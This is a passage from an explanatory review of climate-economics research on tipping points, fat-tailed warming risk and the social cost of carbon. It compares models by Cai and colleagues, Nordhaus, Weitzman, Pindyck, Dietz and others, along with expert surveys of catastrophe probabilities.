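In the headline result of Cai and colleagues, the social cost of carbon rises from $15 to $116, not to $28. Most of the difference between $28 and $116 comes from how the planner weighs the present against the future.

DICE uses one number for both aversion to risk and aversion to inequality between generations, so someone who dislikes gambles must also be reluctant to give up consumption now for the sake of richer people later. Cai and colleagues separate the two with a formula by the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, which has one number for relative risk aversion and another for the willingness to shift consumption over time, called the intertemporal elasticity of substitution (IES). People with a high IES will readily consume less today in return for more later.

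| Preferences | Price without tipping ($) | Price with five events ($) |
|---|---|---|
| As in DICE: risk aversion 1.45, IES 0.69 | 15 | 28 |
| Risk aversion 0.67, IES 1.5 | – | 104 |
| Default: risk aversion 3.07, IES 1.5 | 36 | 116 |
| Risk aversion 10, IES 1.5 | – | 146 |
| Risk aversion 3.07, IES 2 | – | 151 |

Raising the IES from 0.69 to 1.5 accounts for $76 of the $88 difference between the DICE price with tipping and the final figure. Higher risk aversion accounts for the other $12. The higher IES raises the price because it lowers the discount rate. If consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year and people discount later welfare by 1.5 per cent, the DICE preferences imply a discount rate of about 4.4 per cent, and an IES of 1.5 implies about 2.8 per cent. Tipping events do much of their harm in the 22nd century, so a lower rate increases the present value of that harm more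 than it does for ordinary damage.

Cai and colleagues defend an IES of 1.5 with evidence from stock markets and shareholders. That value implies a discount rate of 2.8 per cent. The near-term rate in DICE-2023 is much higher, partly because of its climate beta, which is doubtful for tipping points. The dispute is about returns on investment and attitudes to time, so evidence about tipping points cannot settle it.

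With their preferred numbers, Cai and colleagues find that the best policy ends carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and holds warming below 1.5 °C. It lowers the chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 from 46 to 11 per cent. They admit that DICE makes this result too easy to reach, because it lets governments cut emissions by more than half immediately at fairly low cost. The $116 price depends less on this assumption than the temperature does.

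### When to act, and what to do afterwards

A random event also changes how the carbon price should move over time. In DSICE, the ordinary part of the price grows by 1.68 per cent a year between 2005 and 2100, while the part due to tipping grows by only 0.81 per cent. The tipping part therefore shrinks relative to the ordinary part, from half its size in 2005 to about a fifth in 2100.

Lontzek and colleagues explain this by treating emissions cuts as insurance. The cuts raise expected output and make it less uncertain, so people should accept a lower return on them than on ordinary investment, and hence a lower discount rate. The argument is correct in principle, but the effect must be small in their model. With its risk aversion of 2, a 10 per cent loss feels like a loss of 11 per cent, so the premium for certainty is only about a tenth of the expected loss.

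How the two kinds of damage grow with temperature probably matters more. Each extra degree adds the same 0.25 percentage points to the hazard, whereas ordinary damage grows with the square of temperature, so each degree adds more damage than the one before. One of their tests fits this explanation. When they left out the random event and made ordinary damage rise with the fourth or sixth power of temperature instead, the extra tax grew faster than the original price. Steepening the damage curve, a common way of representing tipping points, therefore leaves too much of the effort to cut emissions until late.

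In Lemoine and Traeger's draft, by contrast, the extra tax grows from $5.30 in 2015 to $14.40 in 2050, or by 2.9 per cent a year, about as fast as the tax without tipping points. Two of their three events harm people only by changing the climate, which takes time to cause damage. They still find that waiting is expensive. If governments follow a moderate policy and adopt the best one only in 2050, the loss in the draft is $1.9 trillion if they respond at once to any threshold they cross in the meantime, and $3.9 trillion if they ignore the first threshold and respond only to the second. In the published version, tipping points raise the cost of delaying until mid-century by nearly 150 per cent.

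The optimal carbon price usually falls after the event, and drops sharply in DSICE, because the extra tax can no longer prevent it. With several linked events, the change in price depends on which happens first. In Cai and colleagues' model, the price rises if Greenland's ice sheet tips first, because meltwater makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely, and that is the costliest of the five events. If the Atlantic circulation tips first, the price falls but stays above $110, since the other four events can still be avoided. On average, the links between events add only $7 to the price. Lemoine and Traeger likewise found that adding up the separate effects of their three tipping points gives nearly the optimal tax for 2015.

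Planners can also prepare for a loss they fail to prevent. In *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg show that the best response to a possible fall in productivity is to save more, so that people have extra capital to live on afterwards, and to charge a carbon tax in proportion to the marginal hazard. The marginal hazard is how much a little more carbon raises the chance of the event. The tax reduces the risk and therefore the need for savings. In DICE-99 and DICE-2023, nobody would have a reason to save for a catastrophe.

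All these planners know immediately when the event has begun, which is unrealistic because a weakening ocean current may look like ordinary variation for decades. Tankov (2025) drops this assumption in a simple model in which nobody knows how much carbon people can still emit before a tipping point, and measurements of whether they have passed it are noisy. The best policy in his model alternates between strict and lax periods as the perceived danger rises and falls. Some of this alternation probably arises because the model treats policy as a choice of when to switch. Still, the result is a reason not to use the smooth price paths of the other models as a guide to what a government with imperfect information would do.

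### Why Greenland adds so little

Nordhaus studied a different kind of lasting change in *Economics of the disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet* (2019). He added a small model of the ice sheet to DICE and found that melting raises the social cost of carbon only slightly, because the ice melts slowly and the damage is far in the future. The increase was less than 5 per cent at every discount rate and melting speed he tried in the working paper, *Global Melting*. Without climate policy, the ice sheet would probably disappear over the next millennium or so.

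Nordhaus simulated artificial cooling of the planet and found that the ice sheet rebuilds much more slowly than it melts, so he treated its disintegration as effectively permanent. A permanent loss can still have a low present-value cost if it comes slowly enough.

The table shows how speed, size and likelihood combine for the five events in Cai and colleagues' model. The hazard is the yearly chance in per cent for each degree of warming above 1 °C. The fifth column gives the present value of the loss as a fraction of what it would be if the full loss struck at once. It assumes a discount rate of 4 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, and spreads the loss evenly over the time the event takes. The last column multiplies hazard, loss and that fraction, and gives each event's share of the total. These two columns are rough calculations from the published inputs, and they leave out the carbon that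 some events release and the links between events.

| Event | Hazard | Years to unfold | Final loss (% of output) | Value left after discounting (%) | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 0.063 | 50 | 15 | 63 | 38 |
| Amazon forest | 0.163 | 50 | 5 | 63 | 33 |
| El Niño | 0.053 | 50 | 10 | 63 | 21 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.188 | 1,500 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 0.104 | 500 | 5 | 10 | 3 |

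Greenland is the most likely of the five to tip and has the joint second-largest loss, yet it contributes only about 4 per cent of the total. Halving the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate would raise its share to about 6 per cent. Cai and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Greenland as Nordhaus. When they let the ice melt faster in a warmer world, the price barely changed, because the damages "tend to be discounted away anyway". Dietz and colleagues, who built Nordhaus's ice-sheet model into META, also found only a small increase.

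So the studies' findings on Greenland are compatible, but the studies differ on whether the world also faces events that do large economic harm within a few decades. Nordhaus's result doesn't cover such events, and it probably understates Greenland's importance a little because DICE doesn't model the Atlantic currents that the meltwater could disturb.

The fast events account for over nine-tenths of the total in the table, but their loss estimates are its least reliable numbers. Cai and colleagues call the choice of final damages the most problematic part of their calibration, given a "gross shortage" of estimates. For the Atlantic circulation, they started from the loss of 25 to 30 per cent of output that Nordhaus had used for his catastrophe, then cut it to 15 per cent because the combined loss from all five events would otherwise have looked too high. Even after that cut, the five together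 would cost 38 per cent of output. If the true loss from the Atlantic circulation were zero, which is roughly what META implies, the total in the table would fall by almost two-fifths, and refining the hazard rate would not correct for that.

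## Can a catastrophe figure be trusted at high temperatures?

DICE-99 based its estimate of catastrophic loss at 6 °C on a handful of opinions, and since 2007 Nordhaus has mostly estimated losses at high temperatures by extending a curve that he fitted at lower ones. How much this matters depends on how steeply damage rises beyond 3 °C and on how likely the world is to warm that far. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard University, argued that these two unknowns could outweigh everything else in the analysis, including the discount rate. His most famous claim, that the expected loss is infinite, fails if consumption cannot fall below some minimum. But a steep damage curve combined with a small chance of extreme warming still gives an expected loss many times higher than the one in DICE, and nobody has the data to rule out a steep curve.

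### Two curves that agree up to 3 °C

Many different curves pass through a loss of about 2 per cent at 2.5 °C. Economists chose the quadratic mainly because they knew it from other models, according to Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He later proposed an alternative, in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012):

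Ω = 1 − 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

T is warming in °C and Ω is the fraction of output lost. The squared term alone gives roughly the damage in DICE-2007. The other term is tiny at 2 °C but overtakes the squared term between 3 and 4 °C. Weitzman chose it so that output halves at 6 °C and falls by 99 per cent at 12 °C.

The table compares this curve with the DICE-2007 curve. It also includes the exponential curve Weitzman preferred in 2009, here with the DICE-2007 coefficient. All figures are percentages of output lost.

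| Warming | DICE-2007 | Exponential form | Weitzman's 2012 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 °C | 4.3 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 6 °C | 9.3 | 9.7 | 50 |
| 12 °C | 29 | 34 | 99 |

At 3 °C, economists could not tell the DICE-2007 curve from Weitzman's with any data they are likely to have. At 6 °C, Weitzman's curve gives a loss more than five times as large. The exponential form stays close to DICE even at 12 °C, so his 2009 complaint was about still higher temperatures.

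No direct evidence supports either curve at 6 °C. The DICE-2007 figure for 12 °C is hard to believe, because it equals the fall in output in the United States and Canada between 1929 and 1933. Weitzman's 99 per cent loss at 12 °C has some physical support from research on heat stress, which suggests that 11 or 12 °C of warming would at times make it too hot to survive outdoors in the places where about half of humanity lives. His 50 per cent loss at 6 °C has weaker support. It relies on a survey in which climate scientists thought at least one large tipping point was more likely than not in a much warmer world, but that probability does not show how much income would be lost.

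The DICE-2023 curve is steeper than the DICE-2007 curve at high temperatures and no longer keeps the loss below 100 per cent. It gives a loss of 50 per cent of output at 12 °C and 100 per cent at 17 °C, but Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated it only up to 4 °C.

### How likely is extreme warming?

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The IPCC's 2007 report put it at about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C, but said much higher values were possible. Weitzman averaged the 22 studies behind that judgement and got a 5 per cent chance of more than 7 °C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10 °C.

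Weitzman then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming itself releases from frozen soils, wetlands and forests. Without feedback, a doubling of CO₂ would cause 1.2 °C of warming. With a feedback of strength g, it causes 1.2 / (1 − g). A sensitivity of 7 °C corresponds to a g of 0.828. An ice-core estimate suggests that the extra gases add 0.067, which raises g to 0.895 and the warming to about 11.5 °C. A small addition to g has a large effect when g is close to 1. By the same method, 10 °C becomes 22.6 °C. He rounded the results to a 5 per cent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20 °C, a couple of centuries from now, and called these numbers "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

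Weitzman's numbers now look too high. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely (at least 90 per cent) that climate sensitivity lies between 2 and 5 °C. The argument doesn't depend on his exact numbers, though, because it concerns how quickly the probabilities shrink at higher sensitivities.

In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. In a normal distribution, which has thin tails, a result more than three standard deviations above the average occurs only 0.13 per cent of the time, as Conte and Kelly (2021) note in a review. They use "fat" only for tails that shrink like a power of the distance from the average, while Weitzman also includes the lognormal distribution, whose tail shrinks somewhat faster.

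The next table shows the chance of exceeding three temperatures under four distributions, calculated from the published parameters. Ackerman, Pindyck and Dietz each used one of these distributions in work described below. The fourth is a power law drawn through Weitzman's 7 and 10 °C estimates.

| Distribution | Above 7 °C (%) | Above 12 °C (%) | Above 20 °C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, thin tail (Pindyck) | 5.0 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |
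| Lognormal (Ackerman) | 4.8 | 0.36 | 0.013 |
| Power law (Weitzman's points) | 5.0 | 0.44 | 0.044 |
| Log-logistic (Dietz) | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

The four distributions give nearly the same chance at 7 °C. At 20 °C the highest chance is about a thousand times the lowest, and no observation can show which is right. The damage curve determines whether that difference matters.

### A steep curve and a long tail together

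Nordhaus tested DICE-2007 by running it 100 times, with eight uncertain inputs drawn from normal distributions. Runs with more warming had higher incomes on average, because fast economic growth raised both incomes and emissions. The test could reveal little about catastrophe, because it had only 100 runs and normal distributions rarely produce extreme values.

Ackerman and colleagues varied two inputs in the same model. They drew climate sensitivity from the lognormal distribution in the table, and the exponent on temperature in the damage function from a range of 1 to 5, with 2 as the most likely value. They drew up to 500,000 pairs of values and rounded each pair to the nearest of 595 combinations, so they needed only 595 runs of DICE.

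On average, the results barely differed from those of standard DICE. The lowest consumption per person at any time in the next six centuries averaged $6,610, compared with $6,620 in standard DICE, which is the starting level. The best policy ended emissions after 180 years instead of 200. The averages were the same with 1,000 draws as with 500,000, so there was no sign of a loss that grows without limit.

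Severe losses came only when both the power and the climate sensitivity were high. With a power of 2 or 3, consumption never fell below its starting level, even at a sensitivity of 10 °C. With a power of 4, it began to fall at a sensitivity between 3 and 10 °C, and with a power of 5 it fell throughout that range. At a sensitivity of 10 °C and a power of 4 or 5, the best policy ended emissions within 30 years.

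Ackerman and colleagues conclude that raising either the climate sensitivity or the damage exponent alone has only a limited effect. This is truer of incomes than of policy, because at the standard sensitivity of 3 °C, raising the exponent from 2 to 4 or 5 cut the time to reach zero emissions from two centuries to one or less.

Ackerman and colleagues' steep damage curves are easier to reject than Weitzman's because they raised the power on temperature but kept the coefficient, which increases damage at every temperature above 1 °C. With a power of 5, the loss at 2.5 °C is 22 per cent of output, compared with 1.7 per cent in DICE-2007, and few economists would accept that. A curve that keeps the DICE-2007 loss at 2.5 °C needs a power of about 4.6 to reach Weitzman's 50 per cent at 6 °C. Ackerman and colleagues concede that their probabilities for the power are "arbitrary" and "fact-free".

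A simple calculation shows the same interaction without those curves. It assumes that carbon dioxide doubles once and that people with a relative risk aversion of 2 can give up a fixed share of income to avoid all the resulting warming. The table shows the percentage of income they would pay. The calculation ignores growth and discounting, and caps losses at 99 per cent.

| Damage curve | Warming of exactly 3 °C | Warming drawn from the lognormal distribution |
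|---|---|---|
| DICE-2007 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Weitzman's 2012 curve | 2.9 | 53 |

The long tail adds 1.5 percentage points to the price with the DICE curve, and the steeper curve adds 0.4 points at 3 °C. Together they add about 50 points. This shows why modellers who vary one input at a time find only small effects. The combined figure is not a forecast, because the calculation gives people no time to react and treats a loss centuries away as if it happened today. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) estimates that about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from the tail the IPCC labels "extremely unlikely", meaning a chance of 5 per cent or less.

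### The dismal theorem

Weitzman went further in a 2009 paper, arguing that the expected cost of such risks may have no finite limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

1. Compare today with a date about two centuries away. Set today's consumption at 1 and measure future consumption, after all climate damage, by its logarithm. Zero then means no change, and −4.6 means a fall to 1 per cent of today's level.
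2. Ask how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit that they are certain to have in the future. The answer is the average of future marginal utility (the worth of an extra dollar), reduced by a discount factor. With a relative risk aversion of 2, someone living on 1 per cent of today's consumption values an extra dollar 10,000 times as much as someone does today.
3. If the logarithm follows a normal distribution with a known spread, that average is finite. Bad outcomes become rare faster than marginal utility rises.
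4. Nobody knows the spread, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that might be true turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but any finite number leaves it fat.
5. In that tail, marginal utility rises faster than probability falls, so the average in step 2 is infinite.

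Suppose, for example, that the probability density shrinks with the tenth power of the logarithm. Moving from 1 per cent of today's consumption to 0.01 per cent doubles the logarithm, so the density falls by a factor of 1,024 while marginal utility rises 10,000-fold. Doubling the logarithm again takes consumption to a hundred-millionth of today's level, and the density falls by another factor of 1,024 while marginal utility rises 100 million-fold. Each step further into the tail adds more to the average than the one before.

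The theorem holds for any discount rate and any risk aversion that stays above zero. Weitzman concluded that arguments about discounting might matter less than arguments about the worst cases, but not that people should spend everything they have on preventing climate change.

Weitzman assumes that the logarithm of consumption falls linearly with temperature, and says that a fall with the square of temperature would also work. In DICE-2007, losses level off at very high temperatures, and the logarithm of consumption falls much more slowly. At a risk aversion of 2, marginal utility then rises only with about the fourth power of temperature, so its average is finite if the chance of extreme warming shrinks faster than the fourth power of temperature grows. A power law through Weitzman's probability estimates for 7 and 10 °C shrinks with a power of about 4.5, which makes the average just finite,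 but one through his estimates for 10 and 20 °C shrinks with a power of 2.3, which makes it infinite. A fat tail in temperature therefore leads to the theorem's result only if the damage curve turns it into a fat enough tail in consumption.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman knew that an infinite price is useless for policy, so he put a floor under consumption. He derived it from the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption, a person would pay 1 per cent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. For a risk aversion of 2, his formula is:

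floor = 1 / (1 + v)

Here v is the value of a statistical life as a multiple of yearly consumption. A v of 100 puts the floor at about 1 per cent of today's consumption. Weitzman thought the right value for a whole civilization would be far higher. A v of 1,000 puts the floor at 0.1 per cent.

The price is now finite, but it depends heavily on v. Weitzman gives the example of a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. People would pay 33 per cent of their consumption to avoid it if v is 100, 83 per cent if v is 1,000 and 98 per cent if v is 10,000. By comparison, they would pay 0.77 per cent to avoid a 1.2 per cent chance of the 30 per cent loss in DICE-99. The size of the worst loss therefore matters far more than its probability, and nobody has a good way to measure v for a civilization.

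The 53 per cent in the earlier table is similarly sensitive to the maximum loss assumed. It falls to about 32 per cent if losses cannot exceed 90 per cent and rises to about 68 per cent if they can reach 99.9 per cent.

Dietz (2011), in *High impact, low probability?*, tested the choice of bound in PAGE, a full climate-economy model. He switched off the model's separate catastrophe term to avoid counting the same harm twice, and replaced two inputs. He drew climate sensitivity from the log-logistic distribution in the earlier table, and the exponent on temperature in the damage function from a lognormal distribution with a most likely value of 1.7 and a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 3.8.

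With the Stern Review's narrower inputs, damage did not equal all of the world's consumption in any of his 1,000 runs. With the new inputs, it did at some point before 2200 in 5.9 per cent of runs, and at least one region lost all its consumption in 14.4 per cent. Holding greenhouse gases to roughly 550 parts per million cut the 5.9 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

Dietz then capped the loss at different levels and calculated the cost of climate change as a share of present income per person. The table shows his results, in per cent, with the Stern Review's low discount rate.

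| Largest possible loss of consumption | Cost of climate change |
|---|---|
| 75 | 11.7 |
| 99 | 15.5 |
| Just under 100 | 19.5 |

Most of the increase comes as the cap approaches 100 per cent, but the cost seems to level off at about 20 per cent. Raising the discount rate on welfare from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent a year lowers the cost with a 99 per cent cap from 15.5 to 8.4 per cent. Dietz concludes that the discount rate still matters when catastrophes are possible, as long as losses have a limit, the catastrophe is decades away and its probability is small.

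His conclusion is sound for any cap that people would seriously propose, but the levelling-off probably comes from his method. He argues that a run cannot lose more than 100 per cent of its welfare, and that only 5.9 per cent of runs come close. That works if the percentage loss is calculated for each run and then averaged. Weitzman averages utility across all possible futures first, so a single future with almost no consumption can pull the average down without limit. With Weitzman's method, the cost would keep rising towards 100 per cent as the cap did, though very slowly at the risk aversion of 1 used for these figures.

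### What Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

Nordhaus accepts part of Weitzman's case. In his paper for the Collège de France, he agrees that fat tails and unlimited exposure imply an infinite expected loss, but only when both hold. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he credits Weitzman with an important point about the choice of probability distributions but finds the theorem's conditions too restrictive to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. By 2011, when Nordhaus published *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, the disagreement had narrowed to when economists may use cost-benefit analysis, and he found no universal rule.

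He also compared climate change with other unlikely disasters. As Dietz reports the argument, societies evidently do not behave as if any chance of ruin justified unlimited spending. Governments spend only a few million dollars a year on asteroid research, and work on biotechnology and nanotechnology continues despite tiny risks of catastrophe.

Weitzman estimated that a climate cataclysm was about 10,000 times as likely over the next two centuries as the impact of a very large asteroid, though his own figures, a 1 per cent chance of cataclysm and one impact every 100 million years, give 5,000. This is a good reason to spend more on climate change than on asteroids. But if the price of a fat-tailed risk is infinite, making the risk 5,000 times as likely doesn't raise the price. By relying on the ratio, Weitzman treats both prices as finite, which is the more sensible position.

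Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that it makes little sense to assume that marginal utility, the worth of an extra dollar, rises without limit. Once it has a ceiling, he says, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify a higher payment than a fat-tailed one. The rough calculation above shows the same effect. With Weitzman's 2012 curve and a 99 per cent cap, a normal distribution centred on 5 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C gives a price of about 65 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the lognormal distribution centred near 3 °C.

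Pindyck is right about the infinite number, which comes from applying a utility function that economists adopted for its convenience at ordinary incomes to a hundred-millionth of today's consumption, a level at which everyone would be dead. Weitzman replies that a cap only replaces the infinite number with a large one that depends on the cap, and the figures of 33, 83 and 98 per cent support him. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much to spend, but it is a valid warning that the answer depends on a number nobody knows.

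If losses are capped, the far tail matters much less than the theorem suggests. On Weitzman's 2012 curve, 12 °C of warming destroys 99 per cent of output, so a run that reaches 20 °C loses little more than one that reaches 12 °C. The chance of exceeding 12 °C varies about ninefold across the four distributions, while the chance of exceeding 20 °C varies a thousandfold. Damage between about 4 and 10 °C of warming has a greater effect on the price, and neither Nordhaus nor Weitzman has measured it.

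### What people would pay to cap warming

Pindyck's alternative avoids both extremes. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2009), he asks what constant share of consumption society would give up forever to keep warming in a hundred years below a chosen limit. This measure resembles the price in DICE-99, but it covers all the damage from warming, and people start paying today. It does not show whether the money would be enough to stay below the limit.

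He fitted a thin-tailed gamma distribution to an average warming of 3 °C and to Weitzman's estimates of a 5 per cent chance of more than 7 °C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10 °C. In his model, warming continues after the first century and eventually doubles, so a world that is 5 °C warmer after 100 years is 7.5 °C warmer after 200 and approaches 10 °C.

Damage in his model slows economic growth instead of lowering output for a single year:

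growth rate = g − γ × T

Here g is growth without warming and γ is the growth lost per degree of warming. If warming later reverses, growth recovers but the lost income does not return, so the model includes lasting harm, which DICE lacks. Pindyck set γ from other climate-economy models, in which 4 °C of warming reduces output by 1 to 5 per cent.

The table shows the share of consumption that people would give up to keep warming below 3 °C. Growth without warming is 2 per cent a year. Except in the last row, people give future welfare the same weight as their own.

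| Case | Share of consumption (%) |
|---|---|
| **Risk aversion of 2, only temperature uncertain** | |
| Main case | 0.53 |
| Distribution with 50% more skewness | 0.49 |
| Distribution with 50% more variance | 0.69 |
| Twice the damage | 1.12 |
| **Risk aversion of 1, temperature and damage uncertain** | |
| Main case | just under 6 |
| The same warming after 75 years instead of 100 | 8 |
| Average warming of 5 °C instead of 3 | 10 |
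| Future welfare discounted at 1% a year | under 2 |

Changing the tail of the temperature distribution has little effect on the price. Greater skewness lowers it slightly, because with the same average and variance, some of the probability moves to lower temperatures. Doubling the damage doubles the price. Lower risk aversion raises the price, because the risk aversion parameter also sets the discount rate on consumption, which starts at 4 per cent when the parameter is 2 and at 2 per cent when it is 1.

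Pindyck concludes that the numbers support starting with moderate cuts in emissions. Even moderate cuts would be expensive, since 1 per cent of GDP would have been about $150 billion a year for the United States alone.

His low prices depend mostly on the mild damage he assumes. Even if warming reaches 7 °C after a century and the harm per degree is near the top of his range, output is only 9 per cent lower, and he puts the chance of anything worse at 0.9 per cent. He gives little probability to any loss close to the catastrophe in DICE-99, let alone Weitzman's. Like the first row of the table with the two damage curves, his study combines a long-tailed temperature distribution with a gentle damage curve, so a low price is to be expected.

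To justify a growth effect, Pindyck cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years, by Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, that points to much larger damage than he assumes. It found that an extra degree lowers growth in poor countries by 1.1 percentage points in the short run, and by 0.51 points after people adapt. Poor countries produce about 27 per cent of world output, so the smaller figure implies a fall of about 0.14 points in world growth. Pindyck's average γ is 0.014 points, a tenth of that. Since doubling the damage doubles the price, a tenfold increase would probably raise the price in his main case from 0.53 per cent to above 5 per cent. The study's estimates come from ordinary variations in temperature and may not hold for lasting warming, but Pindyck gives no reason to prefer the models' figure.

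### Several catastrophes at once

Climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, and in DICE the price of catastrophe is only part of the damage. *Averting Catastrophes* (Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, 2015) shows that adding up separate prices gives the wrong total when the prices are large.

In their model, catastrophes of several kinds strike at random and permanently lower consumption. For each kind, w is the share of consumption that people would give up for good to eliminate it. The shares themselves do not add up, but this quantity does:

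(1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

where η is relative risk aversion. With the value of 4 from DICE-99, it becomes (1 − w)^−3 − 1. Suppose people would pay 10 per cent to remove either of two threats. The quantity is 0.372 for each and 0.743 for both, which corresponds to a w of 16.9 per cent instead of 20. For five such threats it is 29.5 per cent instead of 50. People who have already paid to remove one threat have less left to spend, and the future they are protecting is already safer.

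Suppose that eliminating either of two threats costs 8 per cent of consumption. People would pay 10 per cent to eliminate either one alone, so eliminating each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. After eliminating one, however, they would pay only 7.7 per cent of their remaining consumption to eliminate the other, so they do best to eliminate only one. Martin and Pindyck conclude that a society has to consider all catastrophes together, and should not necessarily avert every catastrophe for which the benefits of doing so exceed the costs.

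But a world that also faces pandemics and nuclear war has a bleaker future on average than one that faces only climate change, so people would pay more to remove the climate risk if the other dangers remain. DICE leaves out those dangers, so its price for a climate catastrophe is too low if governments ignore them, and may be too high if governments spend heavily on preventing them.

Adding catastrophic loss to other damage only slightly overstates the total for the allowances that Nordhaus and his co-authors actually used. In DICE-2023, tipping points cost 1 per cent of output at 3 °C and other damage costs 2.12 per cent, which add up to 3.12 per cent. If gradual damage is treated as one more risk that people could pay to remove, the combined price at a risk aversion of 4 is 3.04 per cent. At 6 °C in the averaged RICE-99 equations, a catastrophe price of 6.94 per cent and other damage of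 about 2.9 per cent add up to 9.8 per cent, but the combined price is 9.1 per cent.

The formula that Nordhaus and Boyer used slightly overstates what people would pay to remove one risk, but its results can be added across catastrophes, because each is exactly one-third of the quantity that adds up in Martin and Pindyck's model. A modeller could add the results for several catastrophes and convert the total into a share of income once, at the end. With a loss of 50 per cent at 6 °C, skipping that conversion would be a serious error. If people would pay 50 per cent of their income to remove each of two separate risks, simply adding the two figures would imply that they would pay everything they have to remove both, while the correct total at a risk aversion of 4 is about 59 per cent.

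## What do experts and newer evidence say about the size of the risk?

Later surveys put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from far below the 1.2 per cent in DICE-99 to about twenty times that, depending on who answered and how the question was worded. In 2015, 365 researchers who had published on climate economics gave a median chance of 10 per cent, and a mean of 22 per cent, that 3 °C of warming would permanently cut world income by a quarter. In 2021 a larger group answered a different question, and their typical answers imply a chance below 1 per cent. Studies of past weather have raised estimates of ordinary damage, in one case to about the size of the DICE-99 catastrophe, but they cannot measure the chance of an event that has never happened.

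### The 1994 answers inside DICE

Nordhaus and Boyer took only two average probabilities from the 1994 survey. Roughgarden and Schneider used the spread of its damage estimates to estimate the carbon tax that the respondents' views would justify. They did not use the separate question about catastrophe, but many of the respondents' high damage estimates were large enough to count as catastrophic.

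Roughgarden and Schneider fitted a Weibull distribution, which can have a longer tail on one side, to the low, middle and high estimates from each of the 18 people who gave figures. They averaged the 18 distributions with equal weights. For 6 °C of warming by 2090, the combined distribution gives an even chance of losing less than 6 per cent of world output and a 4 per cent chance of losing half. They then drew 1,000 pairs of losses, one for 3 °C and one for 6 °C, fitted a damage function through each pair and ran an early version of DICE with it.

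With Nordhaus's own damage function, the best tax for 1995 was $5.24 per tonne of carbon, or $1.43 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The most common result in the 1,000 runs was also close to zero, but a quarter of them gave at least $50 per tonne of carbon, and the highest was nearly $200. The median and mean taxes were three to eight times Nordhaus's. About a third of that gap came from the respondents' higher average damage. The rest came from the lopsided spread of their damage estimates, because a mild damage function can lower the tax by at most about $5 while a severe one can raise it by almost $200.

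Each run treats its damage function as known, so the results show the best tax if a particular view is right. A government has to choose one tax without knowing which view is right. The exercise also relies on the same 18 people, and the natural scientists' middle estimates alone raise the tax about sixfold.

### The 2015 survey

Howard and Sylvan ran a much larger survey in 2015 at the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University's law school (*The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd*, 2016). They wrote to 1,103 people who had published on climate change in leading economics and environmental economics journals since 1994, and 365 replied.

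Howard and Sylvan copied Nordhaus's slowest warming scenario, 3 °C by 2090, and his definition of catastrophe. They asked for the probability of "a 25% loss or more in global income indefinitely", reminded respondents that output fell by about a quarter in the Great Depression, and mentioned tipping points as a possible cause. The next table compares the answers with the earlier figures. The last column is the share of income that people with a relative risk aversion of 4 would pay to remove the risk, calculated by the exact method and assuming a 25 per cent loss everywhere.

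| Source | Chance of catastrophe (%) | Expected loss (% of income) | Willingness to pay (% of income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 survey, median | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1994 survey, mean of all answers | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| DICE-99 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2015 survey, median | 10 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 2015 survey, mean | 22 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| 2015 survey, authors in economics journals, median | 5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
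| 2015 survey, authors in economics journals, mean | 11.3 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

Even the lowest of the 2015 figures is four times the probability in DICE-99. The typical answer rose from 0.5 per cent in 1994 to 10 per cent in 2015, even though most of the 2015 respondents were economists, who had been the optimists in 1994. Research on tipping points may explain part of the rise, but no new measurement of a catastrophic loss appeared in that time.

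Howard and Sylvan also asked for a best guess of the total loss at 3 °C. The median was 5.5 per cent of output and the mean 10.2. Many of the answers were inconsistent. Howard and Sylvan give the example of a best guess of 30 per cent, which is incompatible with a 10 per cent chance of losing more than 25 per cent. When they fitted a distribution to each person, they dropped about a quarter of the answers for contradictions. Specialists who contradicted themselves within a few questions had probably not thought long about the odds.

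They first planned to add catastrophe to DICE as Nordhaus had, by multiplying the 25 per cent loss by its probability. They dropped this method because some people's best guess was already above 25 per cent, so it would have counted the same loss twice. Instead they drew total losses at random from distributions that matched the answers to both questions. Replacing the damage function in DICE-2013R with the mean best guess raised the social cost of carbon for 2015 from $23 to $113 a tonne, and allowing for catastrophe raised it to $197 in one version. Across all versions, catastrophe added 28 to 109 per cent.

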